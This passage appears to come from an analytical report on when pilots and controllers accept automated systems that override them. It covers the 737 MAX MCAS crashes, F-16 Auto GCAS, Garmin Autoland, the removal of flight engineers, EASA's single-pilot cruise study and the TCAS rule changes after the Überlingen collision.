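The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had conventional controls and none of the A320's hard limits. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat higher and farther forward. At large angles of attack they produced extra lift, which made the nose easier to pull up than the certification rules allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack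 was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

Several design choices made a false activation dangerous:

- MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.
- Each activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had planned on 0.6 degrees and raised the figure during development.
- A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but it started again five seconds after the pilot let go if the sensor still read high.
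- Pulling back on the column, which stopped the tail from running away on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

The US Federal Aviation Administration agreed to Boeing's request to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. Pilots who already flew the 737 moved to the MAX after a short computer course that did not cover MCAS. *On automation and airmanship*, an airline captain's essay in Air Facts Journal, quotes a Boeing official who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company worried about "inundating average pilots with too much information". The essay connects this to a wider change in training, from teaching how systems work to teaching which buttons to press. It describes a captain who has final authority over the aircraft but operates systems "that he is no longer expected to understand".

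A crew had to take three steps to override MCAS permanently: recognise that the tail was moving when it should not, bring the nose back up with the electric trim, and flip two cutout switches. After that, they could move the tail only by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. But a faulty sensor also set off a false stall warning and other alerts, so the crew had to deal with several apparent problems at once.

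On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and landed safely.

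Boeing and the FAA then told airlines about the danger and how to deal with it. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew did use the cutout switches, but with the engines still at take-off thrust, the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people, which brought the total to 346.

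The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines captains both kept full legal authority over their aircraft, and the cutout switches worked as Boeing had designed them. The Lion Air crew lacked the information to use the switches, while the Ethiopian crew had it but ran out of time and physical strength. Both captains had authority in name only, and telling crews about MCAS restored only part of their actual control.

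Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the FAA kept it on the ground for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS still moves the tail without a command from the pilot, but it compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the column, as they would by instinct. Boeing added MCAS to the manual and the FAA required simulator training, so pilots now know about it.

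### Taking control from a pilot who does not act

Hard limits also caused trouble in the F-16 fighter. Its designers had not predicted a kind of deep stall that pilots later met in flight. Rogers reports that the limits left the pilot too little control to recover, so the pilot had to eject. The manufacturer added an override. The F-16 later received a system that takes over completely, and pilots have largely welcomed it.

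The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to stop F-16 pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, these crashes cause 75% of F-16 fatalities, often because the pilot is disoriented, busy with a target or unconscious from the force of a turn. The system tracks the aircraft's position on a stored terrain map and keeps calculating the path of one escape manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at about 5 g. When that path would only just clear the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

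Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a cautious system would interrupt them constantly, and they would switch it off. The engineers therefore required the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent crashes. They used flight tests to learn how late an alert pilot would start a recovery, and set the software to act even later. This leaves less margin above the ground, but a pilot who is awake and looking out will rarely feel the system act. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override it.

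Auto GCAS had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure by the autumn of 2010, according to Air Combat Command. If the tests resembled ordinary flying, the true failure rate is below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit video of another save, in which the pilot had passed out. The latest count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents. This number comes from the manufacturer and leaves out any needless activations, but other forces are buying the system. The US Navy will install it on two of its jets, according to Aviation Week, and Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят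 американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Airline pilots had objected to a similar proposal, for an automatic climb after a ground warning, when Airbus was planning the airliner that became the A380. Rogers called it "unconscionable" to let a system take control after a possibly false warning if the pilot could not override it. False warnings did occur at high altitude, when an aircraft's radar picked up another aircraft circling below, and a sudden climb among circling aircraft could cause a collision. Auto GCAS addresses most of this objection because it uses a map, acts at the last moment and lets the pilot override it.

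Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system the FAA first certified in May 2020, can choose an airport, fly there, tell controllers what it is doing, land and stop the aircraft. Anyone aboard can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if it detects that the cabin has lost pressure or the pilot has stopped responding. The pilot can switch it off at any time.

Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged. It headed for an airport near Denver and wrongly announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator's chief executive, the crew were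 conscious and chose to leave it on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The executive justified that choice by citing 91.3, the rule on final authority, and said the pilots were ready to take over if the system went wrong.

The FAA's statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), adds that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. The operator had reasons to present its crew as in command throughout, and nobody outside the cockpit can easily check how closely they were watching. But on the operator's account, the system was wrong about the pilots' condition, and they still had the information, time and switch they needed to correct it. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland and this was still the only recorded activation, according to *More Than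 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). The system has yet to prove itself with a pilot who really cannot fly, which is the situation people buy it for.

### Which takeovers pilots accept

The timing of a takeover explains the difference better than whether pilots can switch the system off. MCAS had an off switch and still became a scandal, while pilots fly the A320 every day without a simple way to turn off its limits. Auto GCAS acts when the pilot has done nothing about a danger that any conscious pilot would avoid, so it rarely overrides a decision the pilot is trying to make. In both MAX accidents, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots were pulling up as hard as they could.

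The consequences of a mistake also matter. A needless activation of Auto GCAS normally means a few seconds of unwanted climb, and a needless autoland ends with the aircraft on a runway. When MCAS acted on a bad reading, it drove the aircraft towards the ground, then did so again. An Airbus limit can do similar harm, as the Lufthansa crew found, but only if more than one sensor fails. In a milder case, the FAA put wind limits on two Gulfstream business jet models after hard landings in which stall protection had held the nose down close to the runway. Code7700, a website for professional pilots, called the limits "nearly debilitating".

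Pilots also have to know that a system exists before they can accept it. Nobody protested against MCAS during its first 17 months in service because almost no pilot had heard of it, and if the sensors had kept working, there might have been no protests for years. Pilots' acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a design is safe, though it is stronger when they have seen the system act, as F-16 pilots have.

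The F-16's record may not apply to airliners. A fighter pilot often flies alone and can black out in a hard turn, so it is easy to justify a machine that acts when the pilot is unconscious. Airliners seldom manoeuvre hard enough to cause a blackout, and they carry a second pilot who can take the controls if the first cannot fly.

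## Why did the flight engineer disappear while the second pilot stayed?

An airliner's second pilot checks the first one's work and can take over at once if the first collapses. Airlines used to carry a third crew member, the flight engineer, but dropped the job once equipment could do most of it, despite opposition from pilots' unions. Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps, which the unions have also fought. A study for Europe's aviation regulator concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this arrangement to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

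### The third seat

McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, trace the flight engineer's job back to 1933, when Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some aircraft to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. As airliners grew, the engineer got an instrument panel, often facing the side of the cockpit, and used it to move fuel between tanks, watch the engines and run the electrical, hydraulic and cabin pressure systems while the pilots flew. From 1948, American rules required a flight engineer on every airliner certified for a take-off weight of more than 80,000 pounds.

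In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with a workload test. A manufacturer now had to show how many people could safely do all the work in the cockpit, and the FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year. Designers made a two-pilot crew possible by simplifying the aircraft's systems and automating much of the engineer's work. Equipment could monitor a system continuously, switch to a backup when something failed, and alert the pilots only when they had to act.

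The flight engineer had never had the final say over the flight, so removing the position did not reduce the captain's authority. Machines and the two pilots took over the engineer's work. Boeing argued that automatic systems on its planned 757 and 767 would do the engineer's job more reliably than a person could. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, replied that many of the engineer's duties would fall to the pilots.

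Pilots had already competed with flight engineers for the third seat. In 1961 a federal board settled a dispute at one airline in the pilots' favour, and at many airlines the third crew member became a junior pilot. ALPA then tried to keep the third seat on aircraft that legally needed only two crew members. The FAA had certified the 737 for a crew of two, but United Airlines had to fly it with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 to keep their third crew member and gave in two years later.

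### The task force of 1981

In August 1980 the FAA certified a larger DC-9, the DC-9-80, for two pilots. ALPA objected strongly and planned a walkout for 2 March 1981. The government averted it by agreeing to appoint a task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

President Reagan gave a three-member panel 120 days to decide whether two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the coming generation of jets. The chairman, John McLucas, had run both the FAA and the Air Force. Fred Drinkwater headed aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Howard Leaf was an Air Force general and former test pilot. The panel held ten days of hearings and watched crews in the cockpit, while experts from NASA and the Air Force reanalysed the safety records.

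Supporters of a third crew member argued that the extra person added a margin of safety by taking on work when things went wrong, looking out for other aircraft and helping if a pilot fell ill. Most did not claim that two-person crews were unsafe. Manufacturers and airlines answered that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others.

Pilots were divided over crew size. American Airlines' pilots, who had left ALPA years earlier partly because of this issue, took a position between the two sides. The task force noticed that individual pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

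The task force compared the accident records of American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980:

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

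Only the first row showed a statistically significant difference, and injuries from turbulence on the 747 accounted for most of it. Three-person crews did better in the last row, but their flights were about twice as long on average. Most accidents happen near airports, so a longer flight adds many hours but little risk. McLucas and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the rates per departure.

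Some other evidence supported the union. In confidential reports to NASA, two-person crews probably described straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews did. In 37% of the near collisions that three-person crews reported having seen in time to avoid, the third crew member had spotted the other aircraft first. But these reports were voluntary, and many didn't give the size of the crew. In a separate study of approach and landing accidents, the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two of the twelve accidents involving three-person crews.

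The task force found the safety records of two- and three-person crews "statistically indistinguishable". It concluded that two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80, and potentially the 757, 767 and Airbus A310, and that safety did not justify a third crew member. It also judged two-person crews "at least as safe", which the comparison could not prove. Still, those crews had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, so a large hidden danger was unlikely. ALPA had wanted the FAA to test each new aircraft with both crew sizes, but the task force thought no practical experiment could isolate the effect of one extra person.

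ALPA was disappointed but accepted the result. In September the FAA (1981) wrote in its magazine that the question of certifying the new jets for two pilots "has been resolved". Eastern Air Lines had agreed under union pressure to keep a third seat on the 757, but the aircraft went into service with two pilots. Some airlines abroad kept three-person crews for longer. Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three* reports that Ansett ordered its 767s with three-person cockpits. By 1989 Boeing was delivering even the 747 with a two-person cockpit.

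### One pilot awake

On very long flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that two can fly while the others sleep. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would take turns sleeping during the cruise, so the airline could make longer flights without extra pilots. This would mostly remove the third and fourth pilots, while the second would stay on board.

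Aircraft manufacturers took the idea to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the study's literature reviews, industry interviews, a survey answered by about 6,300 people and two simulator experiments. One experiment examined sleep, fatigue and boredom in an A320 simulator, and the other tested normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator.

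The evidence has two large gaps. The A320 experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect. The manufacturers also withheld details of the systems they were developing to support handovers and to detect a pilot who can no longer fly, so the researchers could assess the general idea but not the manufacturers' best version.

Under eMCO the pilots would have to brief each other before and after every rest. Beforehand they would need to agree on what could go wrong and where they would divert, and afterwards the returning pilot would need to learn what had changed. Crews whose rest was interrupted in the A320 simulator found it hard to work as a team again. They had no set procedure for this briefing, so having one might help.

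A pilot who has just woken up may also think poorly for a while, an effect called sleep inertia. It can last up to 35 minutes, according to research that Rutten and colleagues reviewed. In the A320 simulator, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the test left out the worst case. If an aircraft loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people have about 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act sensibly. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

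Most pilots in the failure experiments had trouble following a rule that kept a newly woken colleague out of decisions for a fixed period. They found the rule especially unrealistic when that colleague was the captain. A captain woken by an emergency has full formal authority immediately, but may need half an hour to recover the judgement to use it. Captains already sleep on long flights, but two other pilots stay awake to handle the first minutes of a problem.

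#### Noticing that a pilot can't fly

A pilot left alone might fall ill or fall asleep. In an older simulator study cited by Rutten and colleagues, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten's team found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as well as another pilot. A camera can watch a pilot's eyelids, but sunglasses or poor light may stop it from working. Software can look for odd commands, but a pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for long stretches of the cruise. Pilots would probably reject sensors worn on the body, and European privacy law restricts the use of personal data.

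A flight attendant could look in on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot became incapacitated at a random moment, the next visit would be seven and a half minutes away on average, five times as long as a colleague took to notice. An attendant might also miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no attendants. Train drivers in some countries must regularly respond to a device that checks they are alert. A similar device could work in a cockpit, but it would have to avoid false alarms and not interrupt the flying.

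Impairment may be common. Pilots in the survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which would be about one ten-hour flight in 50. The survey figure comes from *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion study of flights with one pilot throughout. It is a rough guide at best, because the survey didn't define subtle incapacitation and the answers probably include a lot of ordinary tiredness.

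The pilot flying alone may get tired too. In the A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Pilots were also bored. The researchers assumed the pilot would have to stay strapped in for a 150-minute shift, but healthy pilots average a little over two hours between visits to the toilet.

#### Losing the second opinion

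Pilots routinely check each other's settings and decisions. During one simulated medical emergency in the cabin, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew found the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together. This was a single case, but almost all the participants in the failure experiments worried about flying without a colleague to check their work.

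Software could do some predictable checks, such as whether a pilot has entered a possible altitude. It's much harder to write software that can check a pilot's choice of airport when a passenger's condition, the weather and the fuel all matter. Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural replacement for this check. They concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" to two-pilot operations "can currently not be demonstrated".

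EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits and said it matched expectations, but the journalist Thierry Dubois, in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, called it "a change of heart". EASA decided to concentrate on better technology for two-pilot cockpits. It would consider new ways of operating if a "Smart Cockpit" could reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. Manufacturers would first have to prove the benefits with data from normal two-pilot flights.

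### The arguments over flying alone

Manufacturers argue that modern airliners are automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. Two pilots would still be at the controls for take-off and landing, when there is least time to recover if one collapses. Pilots already fly alone for short periods while a colleague visits the toilet or naps for up to 45 minutes under European rules on "controlled rest".

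Supporters also say that longer breaks would leave pilots better rested. Many people who answered the survey had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so, so having two pilots in the cockpit does not guarantee that both are alert. A pilot who has slept properly in a bunk might be safer at landing than one who has struggled to stay awake all night. But Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether eMCO would reduce fatigue overall.

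Rutten and colleagues didn't expect airlines to save money by carrying fewer pilots on long flights under existing limits on pilots' working hours. They saw a possible gain only if regulators allowed longer hours for crews who could sleep on board, and they found no sign that regulators planned to do so. Without that change, airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training without a clear return.

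The international federations of airline pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) set out the opposing case to ICAO in August 2025. Their paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, argues that the concept solves no existing safety problem and that its real purpose is to get more work from fewer pilots. The federations also fear that junior pilots will learn less if they spend much of each flight away from experienced colleagues. They want any change to crew size to make flying safer, while EASA asks for it to be equally safe.

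ALPA credits teams of at least two pilots with preventing accidents in an estimated 50 million events. One pilot might have handled many of the malfunctions alone, so that number does not show how often the second pilot was needed. The 1981 task force faced a similar problem with the third crew member. Unions described accidents that a third crew member had helped to avoid, but the task force also found cases where the third crew member seemed to have contributed to the trouble.

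### Why the outcomes differed

Union opposition cannot explain much of the difference, because pilots' unions fiercely opposed removing both the flight engineer and the second pilot. Members of the Air Line Pilots Association threatened to stop flying in 1981 and still lost the flight engineer's seat, although their resistance kept extra people in some cockpits for years. Pilots were more divided then, however, while in 2025 their international federation had the support of controllers and other transport workers.

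Opposition affected how the European researchers communicated. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes eMCO as a very sensitive topic that drew attention from unions and professional associations. At EASA's request, the project stopped promoting its own website and did not open a LinkedIn account, and EASA kept the project out of public conferences. The researchers consulted pilots' associations and manufacturers, including Airbus. Nothing in the report suggests that pressure changed the findings, and the problems with sleep and incapacitation would exist even if every pilot supported eMCO.

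The 1981 task force had much stronger evidence than the European researchers. It could examine years of airline flights with two pilots, while they had to rely mainly on simulators and surveys. But that record existed only because the FAA had approved two-pilot jets in the 1960s, before they had carried airline passengers. Airlines can't build a similar record for eMCO until a regulator lets them try it.

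The burden of proof had also shifted. In 1981 the FAA had already certified the DC-9-80, and the union had to persuade the task force that a third person would make it safer, so uncertainty favoured the smaller crew. In 2025 the manufacturers had to show that their proposal was as safe as flying with two pilots, which meant that uncertainty now favoured the larger crew.

The second pilot stayed mainly because a lone pilot who became incapacitated would have no substitute. When airlines removed the flight engineer, two people who could fly the aircraft remained. American rules already required the pilots to be able to work the engineer's panel if the engineer fell ill. McLucas and colleagues counted 59 cases of incapacitation on American airliners from 1971 to 1980, ten of them with two-person crews, and knew of no fatal accident caused by incapacitation on the country's scheduled airlines.

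In the companion study, Rutten and colleagues cite American figures from the 1980s that show what can happen on smaller aircraft without a second pilot. On charter and other on-demand flights, pilots became incapacitated 32 times and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airlines, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. The comparison overstates the risk of eMCO, because a lone pilot in the cruise would have a colleague asleep nearby and because the figures predate emergency systems such as Garmin's Autoland.

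European regulators already allow one pilot to fly some small jets, such as Honda's HA-420. They accept the risk partly because these jets carry few people, whereas a large airliner may carry ten to a hundred times as many. To get the same permission for airliners, manufacturers would need equipment that detects a failing pilot about as quickly as a colleague does, and an aircraft that stays safe until the other pilot is fit to take over.

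EASA's plan to try such equipment on two-pilot flights would test part of this, since each pilot could confirm or correct the monitor's readings of the other. If the survey is even roughly right, ordinary flights would include many drowsy pilots but very few sudden collapses, so manufacturers would still need simulators to test how the equipment handles a collapse.

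## Why did pilots and controllers accept a collision system that outranks them?

If an airliner's collision avoidance system tells the pilot to climb while a controller is ordering a descent, the pilot must climb. A controller who knows about the climb must not try to change it until the danger has passed. Keeping aircraft apart is the controller's central duty and the captain has the final say over the flight, but for about half a minute both must accept the computer's decision. ICAO made this a clear rule in 2003, the year after two aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its collision avoidance system.

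### How the system works

The international standard calls the equipment an airborne collision avoidance system, or ACAS. The version that airliners carry is TCAS II. The United States required it on airliners with more than 30 seats by the end of 1993, and European countries followed from 2000. It works without any equipment on the ground. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigation bureau's report on the 2002 collision, describes how it operates:

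1. The system sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It covers up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above and below.
2. It tracks each aircraft's distance, bearing and height, and recalculates every second how long remains until the closest approach.
3. At cruising height, if that time drops below 48 seconds and the vertical gap looks too small, the crew hears "traffic, traffic". The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
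4. Below 35 seconds, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. A green band on an instrument marks the rate to fly.
5. If both aircraft carry the system, their computers coordinate, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other gets "descend".

The system never calls for a turn. Its design assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. If that isn't enough, the system can call for 2,500 feet a minute.

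A controller can often recognise a conflict several minutes ahead, long before TCAS reacts, but in the last minute the cockpit has better data. Law (2002), in *Safety Flash*, a bulletin from the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, explains that a controller's radar picture refreshes every 4 to 10 seconds and usually shows height in steps of 100 feet. When an aircraft suddenly climbs or descends, the displayed height can lag by as much as 500 feet. TCAS queries other aircraft every second, and many of them reply in steps of 25 feet. The controller also has to work out a solution and explain it over a radio channel that may be busy, while TCAS does both in less than a second.

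### "Best judgement and full authority"

Before 2003, ICAO's procedures for flight crews said that nothing in them should stop captains from "exercising their best judgement and full authority" to resolve a traffic conflict. However, an ICAO technical annex warned pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory, and ICAO training guidance from 1997 said they should follow the advisory if a controller's instruction contradicted it. ICAO's *Historical and Future Role of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2003) acknowledges that no ICAO provision had required this.

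Countries had different rules for when the collision system's advisory conflicted with the controller's instruction. European joint procedures and American guidance put the advisory first, while in Russia the controller's instruction took precedence, according to FlightGlobal. Two crews could therefore collide even if each followed its own country's procedures.

The rules already barred controllers from trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reported an advisory. They also ended the controller's responsibility for separation when an aircraft left its assigned path to comply.

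On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines planes, a 747 and a DC-10, almost collided over Japan with 677 people aboard. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but mixed up the call signs, so the 747 began to descend. The collision system then issued the 747's crew an advisory to climb. Law explains that the 747's pilot could see the DC-10 and kept descending because the company's procedures put avoiding traffic by eye ahead of following advisories. The DC-10's pilot correctly followed an advisory to descend, but stopped descending on seeing the 747 at the same height. The 747's pilot dived at the last second and passed about 10 metres below the DC-10. The manoeuvre seriously injured nine passengers and two crew members, according to Albright (2012), who writes for professional pilots.

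Japan's investigators recommended that ICAO strengthen its warnings about manoeuvring against an advisory and stress that pilots should follow the advisory over a controller's instruction. According to ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), their report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after a collision of the kind they wanted to prevent.

### Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The two aircraft were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet, near the German town of Überlingen on Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

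That controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. During maintenance that night, the radar display had lost its visual conflict warning, and the controller did not know. The telephones were also out of order. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus heading to a nearby airport.

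The BFU reconstructed the last two minutes from recordings. Its times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:49 | Last moment when a normal descent order to the Tupolev would have kept the aircraft properly separated |
| 21:34:42 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic". The aircraft are about 10 nautical miles apart |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet. Its pilot in command, an instructor, tells the pilot at the controls to go down |
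| 21:34:56 | The controller's message ends. The Tupolev's crew gets an advisory to climb just as it starts down, and the Boeing's crew gets one to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb. The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order, then wrongly places the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right. It is on the left |
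| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's crew gets an advisory to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's crew gets an advisory to climb faster, and the copilot speaks up again. Zurich's radar shows the Boeing's descent for the first time |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

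All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

The BFU found that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the other aircraft on their display more than two minutes before the collision and later saw its lights. But they could not judge its height or path in the dark, with the two aircraft closing at about 710 knots. The controller's order reached them seven seconds before the TCAS advisory and seemed to settle what they should do. The BFU assumed that they would have followed TCAS without that order.

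The pilots' manual contradicted itself. One passage prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory, while another described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions. A table listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. The pilots had studied TCAS in class but had never practised with it in a simulator. The copilot, who questioned the descent twice, had no assigned duties on the flight, and the instructor was a senior figure in the company.

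TCAS can reverse its advisories if a crew does the opposite of what it was told, but only when the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost together, so TCAS issued no reversal. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed roughly 600 feet below it, even at the ordinary rate of descent, so following the controller was more dangerous than doing nothing.

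The controller was formally responsible for both aircraft but did not know that either crew had received an advisory. Albright writes that the father of one of the victims later murdered the controller. The BFU named the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory as immediate causes. It also blamed the inconsistent international rules on TCAS, and it blamed the Swiss air navigation company's management for the staffing.

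### What changed in 2003

In August 2002 ICAO urged governments to make sure crews followed advisories even against a controller's instructions. The BFU asked in October for a binding international requirement, and ICAO amended its procedures in May 2003. Under the new text, which Albright reproduces, pilots must:

- respond to an advisory immediately, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft's safety;
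- follow it even if a controller's instruction conflicts with it;
- never manoeuvre in the opposite direction;
- tell the controller as soon as their workload allows, and return to the controller's instructions once the conflict is over.

The controller may still pass on information about other traffic. The controller becomes responsible for separation again after acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its assigned path, or when the crew accepts a new one. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation office FOCA, states that pilots must obey a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts the controller's instructions.

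The controller's responsibility can lapse before the controller knows it. At Überlingen, 23 seconds passed between the advisory and the Boeing crew's report, partly because the radio channel was busy. The BFU recommended sending advisories automatically to controllers' screens, an idea ICAO was still reviewing in 2003.

Pilots keep some authority under this rule. They can refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over any advisory. On most aircraft they still fly the manoeuvre themselves. The BFU accepted in principle that a pilot should have the final power of decision, but argued that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

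A rule requires pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory, but the system itself can't force them to. The advisory is only at level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the computer offers a single suggestion. On an Airbus, by contrast, the controls themselves enforce a limit on bank, whether or not the pilot agrees with it.

### Objections

Three months after ICAO changed its procedures, the Russian Federation's *Controller/Pilot Interaction in Solving the Problem of Conflict Resolution* (2003) warned that pilots could again receive contradictory commands, especially near airports, where controllers may legally bring aircraft almost close enough together to set off TCAS. It also warned that a false advisory could send an aircraft out of a safe position and into a new conflict. The paper asked ICAO to study how controllers and pilots should work together and what role each safety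 system should have, but it did not ask ICAO to put the controller first again.

ICAO had already recognised that TCAS could not resolve every possible collision, might cause some, and produced many nuisance alerts when nothing had gone wrong with separation. Technical experts considered giving the system more information to reduce these alerts, but rejected the idea because an error in the shared data could then defeat both normal separation and the last defence against a collision. FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL instead asked pilots to slow their climb or descent to 1,000 feet a minute or less in the last 1,000 feet before their assigned altitude. TCAS is then less likely to react to an aircraft that is about to level off.

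One of Law's cases shows how an advisory can endanger a third aircraft. A 737 and an ATR 72 turboprop were flying towards each other at 7,000 feet. The ATR's pilot followed an advisory to descend, but the 737's pilot also descended, following the controller's instruction instead of the advisory to climb. The ATR then had to descend so far that it came into conflict with another aircraft at 5,000 feet. Law calculates that if both pilots had followed their advisories, they would have passed 600 feet apart after moving 300 feet each. The case supports Russia's worry about new conflicts, but it also supports obeying the system, since the ATR had to descend further only because the 737's pilot didn't follow the advisory.

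### Why the professions could accept it

A pilot's own judgement is worth little in these encounters because each aircraft's manoeuvre has to fit with the other's. A captain who chooses a different direction has to guess what the other crew will do. According to ICAO's training guidance, a pilot who ignores an advisory also limits the other aircraft's options, leaving its system less effective than if the first aircraft had carried no TCAS at all. Pilots can usually defend their discretion by arguing that they know their own aircraft and situation best, but here the most important fact is the manoeuvre planned for the other aircraft, which the two computers exchange and the pilots don't know.

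The rule also takes little authority from pilots. They already had the right to depart from a controller's instructions when safety required it, and they give up only the choice between climbing and descending, for less than a minute. If a pilot and a controller disagree, the advisory strengthens the pilot's position.

Controllers lose authority and responsibility for the same short period, when their information about the aircraft's height is least reliable. They also keep their work, because under ICAO's rules the presence of collision avoidance systems must not affect whether an area needs air traffic services, and controllers must keep aircraft safely apart without relying on TCAS. Controllers would have had much more reason to resist if regulators had used the system to justify closer spacing or fewer controllers.

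The international pilots' and controllers' federations now defend the rule together. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, they remind their members that advisories are rare but need a prompt and correct response. They issued the reminder because many pilots were not responding that way.

### How often pilots obey

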